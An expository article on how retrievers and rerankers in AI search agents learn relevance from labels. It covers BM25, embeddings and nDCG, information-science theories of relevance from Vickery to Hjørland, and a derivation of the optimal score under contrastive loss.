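# Whose notion of relevance do retrieval components in AI agents learn?

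## Retrievers, rerankers and relevance labels in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools repeatedly until it has an answer. When the task needs information from outside the model, one of the tools is a search tool, and researchers call this agentic search. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "simply models using tools in loops", with a surrounding program, the harness, that executes the tool calls and returns the results to the model. The search tool can be a simple command such as grep, which finds a string of characters in files, or a commercial web search engine. Often it combines a retriever, which picks a short list of candidate documents from a large collection, with a reranker, a slower and more precise model that reorders the list.

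AI agents pair a large language model with a small retriever because no large language model can read millions of documents for every question, while the retriever can search them in under a second. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) timed a single retrieval and an agent that called a retriever repeatedly, both on a set of business documents. The single retrieval took 0.67 seconds. The agent took 107 seconds on average and used about 764,000 input tokens (word fragments) per query. The agent therefore reads only what the retriever and reranker pass to it, and it misses any document they rank too low unless a later search returns it.

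### One run from request to answer

In *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) print a short example of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, searches and reading on one task. A user asks which station merged with Immaculate Heart Radio in 2017. The agent first reasons that it has no merger information yet and should search for some. It then writes its own search query, called a sub-query, from the quoted fragments "Immaculate Heart", "merged" and "2017". The search returns ten results, which the agent sees only as snippets. One snippet mentions a company named Relevant Radio, and the agent opens that document in full and finds a merger announcement. After more rounds, the agent answers that the station is WMJR in Nicholasville, Kentucky. Real runs are longer. Zhou and colleagues counted about 17 searches and four opened documents per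 run across 34,619 completed trajectories.

Their set-up had no reranker. Where there is one, it sits between the search tool and the agent. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the reranker receives the sub-query and the list of web search results, and passes only the subset it selects to the agent.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, write one turn of this loop as two equations:

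$$q_t = A(q_u, s_0, q_0, D_0, \dots, s_t), \qquad D_t = f(q_t)$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $q_u$ the user's request, $s$ the agent's reasoning at each turn, $q$ its sub-queries and $D$ the lists of retrieved documents. The function $f$ is the retriever and reranker together. The agent writes each sub-query using everything so far, while $f$ receives only the current sub-query, $q_t$. The user's request and the agent's reasoning therefore affect the ranking only through the wording of the sub-query.

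### Three ways to score a document

The oldest method still in wide use is keyword matching, and its standard formula is BM25. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{f_t+k_1 B}, \qquad w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}, \qquad B=(1-b)+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}$$

The sum runs over the words that the query and the document share. The first factor, $w_t$, gives rare words more weight. Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$. The second factor grows with $f_t$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but levels off. Through $B$, it also corrects for the document's length $\ell$ relative to the average length $\bar{\ell}$, so that a long document does not score higher merely because it contains more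 words. An engineer chooses $k_1$ and $b$. BM25 can run without anyone having judged the relevance of any document. Its weakness is that it does not match different words with similar meanings, such as "tragic love story" and Shakespeare's "star-crossed lovers".

An embedding retriever gets around this with a neural network that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network has learned to give texts that belong together vectors that point in similar directions, and the retriever usually scores a document by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. The largest model in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Embedding* series (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces 4,096 numbers per text. A document's vector does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute all the document vectors in advance. Each search then needs only one new vector, for the query, and many quick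 comparisons.

A reranker reads the query and the document together, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. This requires a full pass through the network for every pair, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, so nobody runs a reranker over a whole collection. Typically, BM25 fetches 100 candidates and the reranker keeps ten. The Qwen3 reranker is a language model whose prompt contains an instruction, the query and one document. Its score is based on how probable "yes" is as the next word compared with "no".

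### Labels, test collections and two measures

Embedding retrievers and rerankers learn what to score highly from relevance labels. A label consists of a query, a document and a judgement $r$, which may be a yes or no or a grade on a scale. The labeller is the person or system that supplied the judgement. Training adjusts the model's weights so that documents labelled relevant to a query score higher than the others. For the Qwen3 models, a training example consists of an instruction, a query, one relevant document and several irrelevant ones.

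Labels are also used for testing. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries and labels that connect them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a test collection for agents, with 830 very hard factual questions and 100,195 web documents. OpenAI's o3 model was given each question with its answer and proposed pages as evidence. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking whether those pages supported every clue in the question, and searched for more where they did not. Each question has about six evidence documents on average. The students judged relevance to the whole question, not to the sub-queries an agent would later write.

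Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a system found, regardless of their order. The usual measure of order is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting the best documents first. Lin, Nogueira and Yates discuss the query "Black Bear Attacks" from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search systems. They ask whether a document about brown bears, or grizzlies, would be relevant to it. The person searching might care about bears in general or only about black bears. Suppose a retriever returns four documents for this query in the order below, and two labellers who read the query differently grade them from 0 to 2.

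| Rank | Document | Grade, if only black bears count | Grade, if any bear counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News report of a grizzly attack | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Study of why black bears attack | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Fixtures of a team named the Black Bears | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Park notice on food that attracts black bears | 1 | 1 |

A document with grade $r$ at rank $i$ contributes $(2^r-1)/\log_2(i+1)$, so grade 2 is worth 3 points and grade 1 is worth 1, before a discount that increases with rank. For the first labeller, the sum is $0 + 3/1.585 + 0 + 1/2.322 = 2.32$. The best possible order of the same documents would give $3/1 + 1/1.585 = 3.63$, and the nDCG is the ratio of the two, 0.64. For the second labeller, the sum is 5.32 out of a possible 5.39, which gives an nDCG of 0.99. Recall within the top two results also rises, from one of two relevant documents to two of three.

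The same retriever's score went from mediocre to nearly perfect because a different person labelled the documents. Unlabelled documents cause a related distortion. Standard evaluation programs count them as irrelevant, so a system loses points for retrieving a useful document that no one has labelled.

Test collections also let researchers measure how much retrieval affects an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 model with two retrievers, and it answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the largest Qwen3 embedding model. Meng and colleagues found, using a smaller agent, that BM25 had been running on settings unsuited to long documents, so this gap doesn't show that keyword search is worse in general. Settings suited to long documents raised the smaller agent's accuracy with BM25 from 25.9% to 44.3%, slightly above its 42.1% with Qwen3. When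 they split the documents into short passages, BM25 performed best, and reranking its top 50 results raised recall from 0.616 to 0.716 and accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9%.

An agent can make up for some of a retriever's faults by rephrasing its query and searching again. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues report that the gap between weaker and stronger embedding models shrank by 57% on average when an agent did the searching. Much of the gap remains, however, and rephrasing only helps if the agent has some sign that it is missing something.

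### Where meaning drops out on the way to a label

Between what a user wants and the label that trained a retriever there are three steps, and each can lose something.

A user's request to an agent can leave out part of what the user wants. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out those in which the researcher had reworded the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and last versions, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Three people are a small sample, and selecting reworded questions makes omissions look more common than they are across all requests.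 The researchers may also have learned some of the added details from the first answer. In a controlled experiment that avoids these problems, Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark questions. The agents' reports then covered less of what the full question asked for, although their citations supported the claims about as well as before. The agents often filled the gaps from what they had learned in training instead of asking the user.

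The agent then turns the request into sub-queries. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is looking for a musician who produced a track with a euphoric finale in the back room of a small studio. The agent searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which a conventional embedding retriever treats as a search for video-game studios. The retriever never received the agent's reasoning from one line earlier, which made the purpose clear.

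Meng and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. One of their agents was looking for football matches with a certain attendance and searched for "61,880" with the words "football attendance". They had a language model rewrite such sub-queries as full questions. Given only the sub-query, the model produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which is a question about the number. Given the agent's reasoning as well, it produced a question about which match had that attendance. For SPLADE-v3, a retriever that learns its own word weights, recall was 0.545 with the original sub-queries, 0.550 with rewriting from the sub-query alone, and 0.585 with rewriting that also used the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the purpose of the search rather than from tidying the grammar. BM25, which is suited to short strings of exact words, did worse with either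 kind of rewriting.

The last step is from a query to a label. In TREC, the person who writes a topic also judges the documents for it, so the labels are about as close to the writer's intent as labels can be. Any other labeller has to interpret the words of the query, as with the bears. When Chen and colleagues set out to train AgentIR, they found training labels for whole questions but none for the sub-queries that agents write midway through a task. Labels also usually rate one document at a time, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they can't show that a list of results falls short as a whole. In their example, an agent helping a patient who may have depression searches for "how to treat depression", and every result is on the subject. Yet two of the results repeat each other on psychotherapy, one of those two comes from an unreliable source, and none covers self-regulation, a kind of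 treatment that the patient could have used.

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most search agents use a general-purpose embedding model, such as E5 or BGE, rather than a retriever trained for agents. Zhou and colleagues agree, and add that such retrievers were typically trained on records of human searches. That description is too simple for at least one of the models they name, Qwen3 Embedding, which was first trained on about 150 million pairs of texts generated by a language model. By contrast, the three rerankers that Meng and colleagues tested were all trained on MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine.

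So the parties to a single ranking may never have had any contact with each other. A hiker who asked an agent about bear safety might want the grizzly report at the top, the agent might pass over it because the sub-query it is working on concerns black bears, and a labeller who saw only the query might have marked similar reports irrelevant years before. When they disagree about a document, whose judgement does the ranking follow?

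## What information science means by relevance, and who decides it

Researchers in information science, the field concerned with storing and finding documents, have argued since the 1950s over what relevance means and who decides it. A review by Tefko Saracevic (2007) traces the first discussions to "false drops", the unwanted documents that turned up among search results. In 1955 Kent, Berry, Leuhrs and Perry proposed measuring a search system by its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it finds) and what researchers now call precision (the share of its results that are relevant). Both measures require someone to judge which documents are relevant.

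Suppose a woman asks an AI agent for current guidance on blood thinners (anticoagulants) for her mother. The mother is 81, takes one of these drugs for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and has advanced kidney disease. The two of them see the cardiologist on Thursday. The kidneys remove some anticoagulants from the blood, so a dose that suits most people can build up and cause bleeding when the kidneys work poorly. The agent writes the sub-query "anticoagulant guidelines atrial fibrillation elderly", which leaves out the kidneys. Six documents in the collection might come first:

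- a links page on a health site, which repeats the words of the sub-query many times and has little other text
- a general guideline on anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation, written with the typical patient in mind
- a dosing table for doctors, with the right dose of each anticoagulant in atrial fibrillation at each level of kidney function
- a leaflet for families, in plain language, on blood thinners and kidney disease
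- a page for carers on the warning signs of bleeding and whom to call
- a laboratory study of how much of the mother's drug leaves the body through the kidneys, done on healthy volunteers, with no mention of atrial fibrillation or guidelines

### Vickery's two answers

Brian Vickery, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, gave two papers to a conference on scientific information whose proceedings came out in 1959. He gave two different accounts in them of who decides what is relevant.

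Vickery's *The Structure of Information Retrieval Systems* describes a search system as a network of subjects, each made up of one or more terms. A subject with two terms includes any subject that adds a third, so "anticoagulants, atrial fibrillation" includes "anticoagulants, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease". A system can return only documents on the exact subject of the search, or it can also return documents on broader subjects, narrower ones and neighbours at the same level. Vickery let the system's designer set these limits of relevance. The daughter therefore has no say in whether the dosing table is relevant to the agent's sub-query. It is relevant only if the designer lets a search include subjects one step narrower.

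In *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, Vickery asked how finely an index should distinguish between subjects. His example was the destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs and the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria. Authors have written about both, which is a reason to index them separately, but someone who searches for one may be glad to find the other. Vickery called this second consideration "user relevance" and gave it priority over the first. He proposed to settle it by studying how people use the system.

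He also sketched a machine that could learn it. The machine would return documents from several levels above and below the subject of the search, users would reject the ones they found irrelevant, and the machine would count the rejections at each level. An operator could then reprogram it to leave out the levels that users rejected most, and Vickery added that "the machine might even re-programme itself". In 1959, he was in effect describing a retriever that learns from its users. But the machine keeps one tally for all users. If most people who search for anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation reject material on kidney disease, the machine will stop returning the dosing table to anyone, including the daughter.

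### The judge's slot in Saracevic's template

By the 1970s there were many more definitions. Saracevic (1975), in *Relevance*, treated relevance as a measure of how effective a contact is between a source and a destination in communication, and tried to find what the competing definitions had in common. The result was a template with five blanks. Relevance is the A of a B that exists between a C and a D, "as determined by an E". In the 2007 review, Saracevic found that almost every definition since then still fitted it. Two people can fill in the blanks differently for the same document, here the dosing table:

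| Slot | Saracevic's examples | A hired labeller | The daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the measure | degree, estimate | grade from 0 to 2 | grade from 0 to 2 |
| B, the relation | correspondence, utility, fit | is on the same subject | helps with Thursday's appointment |
| C, the thing judged | document, fact | the dosing table | the dosing table |
| D, what it is judged against | query, request, information requirement | the sub-query | everything she told the agent |
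| E, the judge | user, judge, information specialist | the labeller | herself |
| Grade | | 1, a side issue | 2, just what she needs |

"Whose relevance?" is a question about who the judge is (slot E). Answering it isn't enough, because what the judge has seen (D) and been told to look for (B) can matter as much. If the mother's own cardiologist sees only the sub-query, he or she may well give the dosing table a 1 too, because nothing in the sub-query points to the kidneys. A stranger who sees the whole request may give it a 2.

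A relevance label fills slots D, C and A, but it usually has no field for B or E. A developer who mixes labels from several sources may therefore be training one model on several different relations that it cannot tell apart.

Saracevic also distinguishes creating relevance from deriving it. A search system creates relevance by following a procedure that matches a query to documents. People derive it by relating what they read to a problem and to what they know. But someone who knows little about a subject has to match words much as a machine does, while an expert can see a use for a document that never mentions the problem. A hired labeller with no medical training can therefore supply judgements close to a machine's.

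### Five kinds of relevance

Most writers in the field now accept that there are many kinds of relevance, as Mizzaro (1997) argued in *Relevance: The Whole History*. Saracevic reduces them to five, which he calls manifestations, and the anticoagulant search would be judged differently under nearly all of them.

System relevance is the relation between a query and the documents that a given procedure retrieves for it. The first document is the one with the highest score. With a keyword formula such as BM25, that could be the links page, since it is short and full of the query's words. Some people have argued that system relevance is always perfect in a narrow sense, because the system returned what matched the query. Saracevic disagrees, and points out that different algorithms return different documents for the same query from the same collection. To judge which algorithm did better, an evaluator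 needs another kind of relevance.

A document is topically relevant if it is about the subject of the query. By that test, the general guideline ranks first for the agent's sub-query, but the dosing table or the leaflet would rank first for the daughter's full request. The agent left out the kidneys when it wrote the sub-query, so the omission does not come from topical relevance as such.

Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, relates the document to what a particular person already knows. Novelty, informativeness and quality all count. The leaflet ranks first for a daughter without medical training, but the dosing table might rank first if she were a nurse. An agent complicates this because it reads the documents and could explain the table in plain words to a daughter without training. The knowledge that matters might then be the language model's, and some researchers propose ranking documents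 by their usefulness to the model instead of the user.

Situational relevance, or utility to the user, relates the document to a task or decision. The daughter has to decide what to raise with the cardiologist on Thursday. The dosing table ranks first because she can use it to check whether her mother's dose is in the right range.

Affective relevance relates the document to a person's goals, emotions and motives, and its criteria include satisfaction and success. If the daughter wrote to the agent because she feared a bleed, the page on warning signs comes first. This kind of relevance is the most disputed of the five. Cosijn and Ingwersen (2000) treated it as a dimension that runs through the other kinds, and added a socio-cognitive relevance that depends on a person's social and cultural setting. Saracevic allows that affective relevance may underlie the other kinds, especially situational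 relevance. User intent, what the person is trying to achieve, spans situational and affective relevance.

### Cooper and Wilson: relevance as logic

William Cooper (1971) wanted a definition that did not depend on anyone's reaction to a document, and built one from logical consequence. Take a question with a yes or no answer and write it as a pair of statements, $p$ and $\neg p$. For the daughter, $p$ could be "the standard dose of this drug is too high for my mother". Now look for sets of stored sentences from which $p$, or else $\neg p$, follows. Such a set is minimal if the conclusion no longer follows once any one sentence is taken away. A sentence $s$ from the store $S$ is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set:

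$$\exists M \subseteq S:\; s \in M,\quad M \models c,\quad M' \not\models c \text{ for every } M' \subsetneq M, \qquad c \in \{p, \neg p\}$$

Here $M \models c$ means that $c$ follows logically from $M$.

The laboratory study qualifies. Suppose it contains the sentence "the kidneys remove most of this drug". Other documents in the store, including the mother's medical record, contain the sentences "the standard dose is too high for people with advanced kidney disease if the kidneys remove most of the drug" and "the mother has advanced kidney disease". Together the three sentences entail $p$, but no two of them do. The dosing table also qualifies, because it gives the standard dose as too high in advanced kidney disease and needs only the fact about the mother to entail $p$. A sentence on the history of anticoagulants doesn't qualify, because both sets entail $p$ without it, and adding it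 to either would make that set no longer minimal.

This definition sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant but doesn't rank them, so the table and the study count as equally relevant. It also suits few medical documents, because most make a conclusion more or less likely rather than entail it.

Cooper distinguished logical relevance from utility, the value a user gets from a document. Utility also depends on whether the user trusts the document, can understand it and has seen it before. Two copies of the dosing table have the same logical relevance, but the second has no utility once the user has seen the first.

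Someone still has to write down $p$ before Cooper's logic can determine what is relevant to it. An agent that has left out the detail about the kidneys would write a different question, such as whether guidelines recommend anticoagulants for old people with atrial fibrillation, and the laboratory study would play no part in proving the answer.

Patrick Wilson (1973) built on Cooper's definition but made relevance depend on the person. Under Wilson's situational relevance, information is relevant to someone if, together with what she already knows, it helps to answer a question she cares about, either by proving an answer or by making one more probable. She needn't have asked the question. If the daughter had never mentioned the kidneys to the agent, because she had no idea that they affect the dose, the dosing table would still come first. She knows that her mother has kidney disease and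 cares whether the drug will harm her, and the table connects the disease to that risk.

However, Wilson meant the situation as the person sees it. If nobody had told the daughter about the kidney disease, the table would not be relevant to her situation in this sense, even though it would matter a great deal to her mother. Applying the definition also requires information that no search box collects about what a person already knows and what concerns her.

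### Swanson, Harter and Hjørland: who has the last word

Don Swanson (1986) distinguished two definitions of relevance, which differ on who decides it. Under subjective relevance, "the requester is the final arbiter" (quoted by Saracevic). Under objective relevance, a document is relevant if it is logically related to the request, whether or not anyone has noticed. Swanson took the idea of objective relevance from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that published knowledge exists independently of the minds of the people who wrote it or read it.

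Swanson's research is the best argument for objective relevance. One group of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported that blood is unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, who have poor circulation in the fingers. Swanson put the two together and suggested fish oil as a treatment. Before he did, a specialist in Raynaud's syndrome would have had little reason to mark an article on fish oil as relevant, even though it was. Over a decade, Swanson and Neil Smalheiser found several such links between separate areas of medicine, and clinical tests later confirmed connections of this kind. In the anticoagulant search, the dosing table and the laboratory study are objectively relevant even if the daughter throws the study away after reading its title.

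Stephen Harter (1992), by contrast, drew on a theory of communication by the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber. In their theory, an input is more relevant to a person the more it affects her thinking and the less effort it takes to process. Harter concluded that a document is relevant if it changes what a person thinks, and called this psychological relevance. By this standard, the leaflet ranks first before the daughter reads it, because it has a large effect on her thinking for little effort, and last once she has read it. A fixed relevance label for that query and leaflet can't be right both before and after she reads it.

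Saracevic strongly criticizes the foundations of this approach. He argues that nobody had tested Sperber and Wilson's theory in the twenty years after they first published it, and that Harter had borrowed its terms more than its content. The theory also has difficulty with error. If the leaflet were ten years old and specialists had since changed their advice, it would still change the daughter's mind. Sperber and Wilson count only positive effects, such as reaching a true conclusion, but then someone other than the reader has to judge what is true.

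Birger Hjørland (2010) leaves the decision about relevance to the field of knowledge that the question belongs to. On his account, a document is relevant to a task if it makes the person more likely to achieve the task's goal. In the daughter's case, that depends on facts about drugs and kidneys, which cardiologists know better than she does. The dosing table therefore ranks first, provided that it reflects current evidence, even though she is satisfied with the old leaflet.

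Of all these views, Hjørland's best explains why a user can be wrong about relevance, but it has two problems. First, fields disagree. Hjørland's earlier work showed that empiricists, rationalists, historicists and pragmatists would each apply a different criterion, so slot E has to name a school of thought. Second, cardiology research can establish the risks of stroke and bleeding at each dose, but not which risk the mother would rather take. Similarly, the family is the authority on how much a document about living with the after-effects of a stroke matters to them, which might be a great deal for one family and very little for another.

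### Whether a useful document has to be on topic

Designers of search systems might hope to avoid most of this by finding everything on the topic first and sorting out its usefulness later. Dagobert Soergel (1994) offered a theory under which that would work. As Saracevic summarizes it, a document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question. It is pertinent if it is topically relevant and the user can also understand and use it, and it has utility if it is pertinent and tells the user something new. With $T$, $P$ and $U$ for the three sets of documents:

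$$U \subseteq P \subseteq T$$

If Soergel is right, a retriever can target $T$, and a reranker or the agent can then select $U$ from it. But if some useful documents are outside $T$, the retriever will miss them.

There are many apparent counterexamples. Harter went through articles that were not about the topics he was working on and showed how each had helped him. Green and Bean (1995) collected many more from a thematic guide to religious texts, which refers readers to passages that bear on a theme without matching it. The articles on fish oil and the laboratory study in the anticoagulant search are also examples.

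Soergel's definition is broader than it looks, though, because a document only has to be able to help answer the question to be topically relevant. The laboratory study meets this condition, so it belongs to $T$ after all. The nesting still holds because "topical" now means roughly what Cooper meant by "logically relevant". *Relevance, Rhetoric, and Argumentation* (Huang, 2009), a dissertation that Soergel supervised, develops this broad view much further, with a typology of 227 topical relevance relationships that goes well beyond matching topics.

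Much of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to define a word. Both sides can agree that a useful document must bear on the question somehow, and that it need not be about the same thing. But the narrower meaning, being about the same thing, is the one that matters for a retriever. A retriever compares words or vectors, which gives no basis for placing a study of healthy volunteers near a query about guidelines for the elderly unless its training labels included such pairs. Even if Soergel's nesting is correct, it doesn't guarantee that the first stage of a real system will find what the later stages need.

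Even the wide meaning fits one kind of case awkwardly. The daughter asked about current guidance, and the carers' page on warning signs doesn't help answer that, though it could still be the most useful thing she reads all week. Soergel could reply that the daughter's real question was how to keep her mother safe. But then $T$ depends on user intent, and finding the documents on topic is no longer the easy part.

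### Why search systems settled on the topic

Saracevic calls topical relevance on its own "weak relevance", and the relevance people derive by thinking beyond the topic "strong relevance". Search systems have mostly kept to weak relevance, with good reason.

Topical relevance is stable. The dosing table will have the same subject next month, though it may no longer be useful to the daughter after Thursday's appointment. Topical relevance is also easy to judge, since a labeller needs only the query and the document, and it makes systems comparable. When two laboratories test their retrievers on the same documents, queries and labels, a difference in the scores reflects a difference between the retrievers. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, grants that this approach gave the field an unambiguous goal, defined by things a designer controls. Most evaluations have followed it, from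 the Cranfield experiments that began in the late 1950s to TREC. Swanson had defined subjective relevance with some care, but he thought the problem of accounting for it in a search was "essentially intractable".

In 2007 Saracevic attributed the success of search to its modest goal. Information retrieval had chosen to pursue relevance in its simplest form and was flourishing, while artificial intelligence, which had chosen to pursue intelligence, was struggling. He remarked that "intelligent agent" was still an oxymoron. Nearly twenty years later, agents are among the main users of retrieval results.

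The user-centred reply is that relevance depends on the person searching as well as the topic. William Hersh (1994), writing about medicine, argued that topical relevance is no good for measuring a search system's effect on its users. Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan (1990) argued that relevance shifts with the person's situation and that researchers should model it that way. Studies of users in the 1990s found more than 80 factors besides topic that affected people's judgements, including recency, novelty and quality. On this view, topical relevance is stable only because it leaves out everything that varies. An early paper, *A Note on the Pseudo-Mathematics of Relevance*, had already criticised researchers for building equations on the frankly subjective reports of individual users. The bear search, where the score depended on who had labelled the documents, illustrates the problem. Topical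 judgements are not perfectly stable either, since labellers often disagree about them.

The reply doesn't offer an adequate alternative. User researchers regularly promised that their studies would inform system design, but Saracevic says that when designers answered "Tell us what to do and we will do it", they heard little back. Eighty criteria that change from one person to the next are hard to turn into a training target. He faults both camps, the user researchers for insisting on the primacy of their own approach and the system builders for ignoring users for decades.

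Agents shift this balance somewhat. Topical relevance was a tolerable target while a person looked over the results, because that person could judge what else mattered. The daughter, running her own search, would have skipped the general guideline and added "kidney disease" to the query. When an agent searches for her, she may never see the results, but the agent has her full request. In 1990 a designer had no practical way to get the user's situation into the system, whereas now the agent calling the retriever already has part of it. This weakens the argument from cost. The argument from comparability is as strong as ever, and it probably does more than any theory to keep topical labels in use.

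### What each notion predicts about a trained retriever

If a retriever has learned one of these notions rather than another, its rankings should respond to some changes and ignore others. That makes the notions testable without any need to ask what the retriever "means" by relevance. In the anticoagulant search, a tester could make one change at a time:

| Notion learned | Change | Expected effect |
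|---|---|---|
| Word matching (one form of system relevance) | Repeat the words of the sub-query in a document and add no content | The document rises |
| Topical | Add "kidney disease" to the sub-query | The dosing table and the leaflet rise |
| Cognitive or psychological | Tell the retriever that the reader is a cardiologist, or has already read the leaflet | The leaflet falls |
| Situational | Keep the topic, but change the decision from checking a dose to looking after someone at home | The carers' page overtakes the dosing table |
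| Affective | Keep the topic and the decision, but add that the daughter is afraid of a bleed | The carers' page rises |
| Logical or objective | Replace the finding in the laboratory study with filler on the same subject | The study falls |
| Knowledge of the field | Replace the dosing table with a withdrawn edition in the same format | The table falls |

A retriever that has learned only topical relevance will probably pass the topical test but barely respond to the tests below it. It will probably rank the withdrawn dosing table about as high as the current one, and a second copy of the leaflet right next to the first.

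A conventional retriever will fail several of these tests however good its labels are, because it receives only the sub-query. Even if every label came from a user who judged what helped with a real decision, the retriever could at best favour what suits most people who would type those words. Most of them have no relative with kidney disease, so the general guideline would still come first. To get the daughter better results, the agent has to put the missing facts into the sub-query, or the designer has to give the retriever another input for them. The instruction in the Qwen3 reranker's prompt could carry these facts.

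The tests also have to include documents that are relevant under some notions of relevance but not others. When the sub-query includes "kidney disease", the dosing table is on topic, answers the question, helps with the decision and agrees with what cardiologists know. A retriever that ranks it first could have learned any one of these notions, and we couldn't tell which from a high score on a thousand similar queries.

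## Who produced the training labels, and what a model can learn from them

A retriever can learn one of these notions of relevance from its labels only if the labels reflect it. In the ideal case of unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to fit them, the retriever would learn an average of the labelers' judgments.

A Bing user typed the query "what is ladder move", which ended up in MS MARCO. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) shows two passages from the collection that might answer it. Passage A is about climbing the corporate ladder. Passage B explains the Move instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machinery.

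### The best possible score under the contrastive loss

Developers train most embedding retrievers with a contrastive loss. The model gets a query and a line-up of documents, and has to pick out the relevant one. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{d\in S}\exp(s(q,d)/\tau)}$$

Here $s(q,d)$ is the model's score for document $d$ and query $q$. The line-up $S$ contains one document labeled relevant, $d^+$, called the positive, and several negatives, which training treats as irrelevant. The fraction is the probability the model gives the positive, so the loss falls as the positive's score rises relative to the others. The developer sets the constant $\tau$, called the temperature.

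Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, derive the score that makes this loss as small as possible. Take $\tau=1$. Draw the positive from $p(d\mid q)$, the share of the labels for this query that go to document $d$. Draw the negatives from $p(d)$, which is how often $d$ turns up as a negative whatever the query, and shuffle the line-up. Document $i$ is the positive with probability $P_i$, which is proportional to

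$$p(d_i\mid q)\prod_{j\neq i}p(d_j)=\frac{p(d_i\mid q)}{p(d_i)}\prod_{j}p(d_j)$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so only the ratio in front of it matters. Now let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model gives to document $i$. The average loss on this line-up is

$$-\sum_i P_i\log\pi_i = H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ doesn't depend on the model. The second term measures how far $\pi$ is from $P$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The best model therefore reproduces $P$, and since $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\exp(s(q,d_i))$, its score must be

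$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p(d\mid q)}{p(d)}+C(q)$$

The term $C(q)$ is the same for all documents, so it can't affect their order. *OODBench* (2026) derives the same result for images and captions but keeps the temperature $\tau$, which multiplies the logarithm.

The score reflects how much more often labellers choose a document for this query than it turns up as a negative, not the probability that the document is relevant. The loss fixes this ratio only up to a constant factor, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out, and that factor can differ between queries. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a search went well, and when an agent compares the top scores of two searches, the difference may come from the constant factors.

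### Eighty per cent of labellers mean one thing

Suppose that 80% of labellers think "ladder move" is about careers and choose A, while 20% think of programming and choose B. Suppose also that A and B are equally common as negatives, so $p(A)=p(B)$. Then

$$s^*(q,A)-s^*(q,B)=\log\frac{0.8}{p(A)}-\log\frac{0.2}{p(B)}=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

This expression has no term for the person searching, so a retriever that has learned its labels perfectly always ranks the career passage first, even when a programmer types the query. If 80% of the labellers had been programmers, B would lead by 1.39 for everyone, including people who wanted career advice. The retriever serves most of its users well only if they resemble the labellers.

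A's lead over B also depends on how often each document appears as a negative. Reusing the positives of other queries in the same training batch provides negatives with little extra effort. If A answered many other queries about careers and so appeared as a negative four times as often as B, the two would tie.

### What hard negatives change

Negatives drawn at random are usually too easy. A passage on how to waltz teaches a model little about ladder moves. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are documents that an existing retriever ranks high for the query but that have no relevant label. How often a document turns up as a negative now depends on the query. Write $n(d\mid q)$ for that frequency. It takes the place of $p(d)$ in the best score:

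$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p(d\mid q)}{n(d\mid q)}+C(q)$$

If BM25 supplied the negatives for "ladder move" and returned A four times as often as B, A's lead would disappear even though the labellers' judgements stayed the same. The model learns what distinguishes the labelled documents from those found by the retriever that supplied the negatives. Developers usually combine both kinds of negative in one set of candidates, as in the standard loss that *BiXSE* (2025) sets out, so the denominator in effect mixes the two.

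The difference between positives and negatives needn't have anything to do with relevance. Huang and colleagues describe each document by its content $m$ and its style $a$, and split the ratio in two:

$$\log\frac{p(m\mid q)}{n(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p(a\mid q,m)}{n(a\mid q,m)}$$

If the positives differ in style from negatives with the same content, the second term isn't constant, and even the best possible retriever will score passages partly on style. They do seem to differ in MS MARCO, where passages labeled relevant are on average more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, probably because editors choose clear, well-edited text. Text written by language models is even more predictable.

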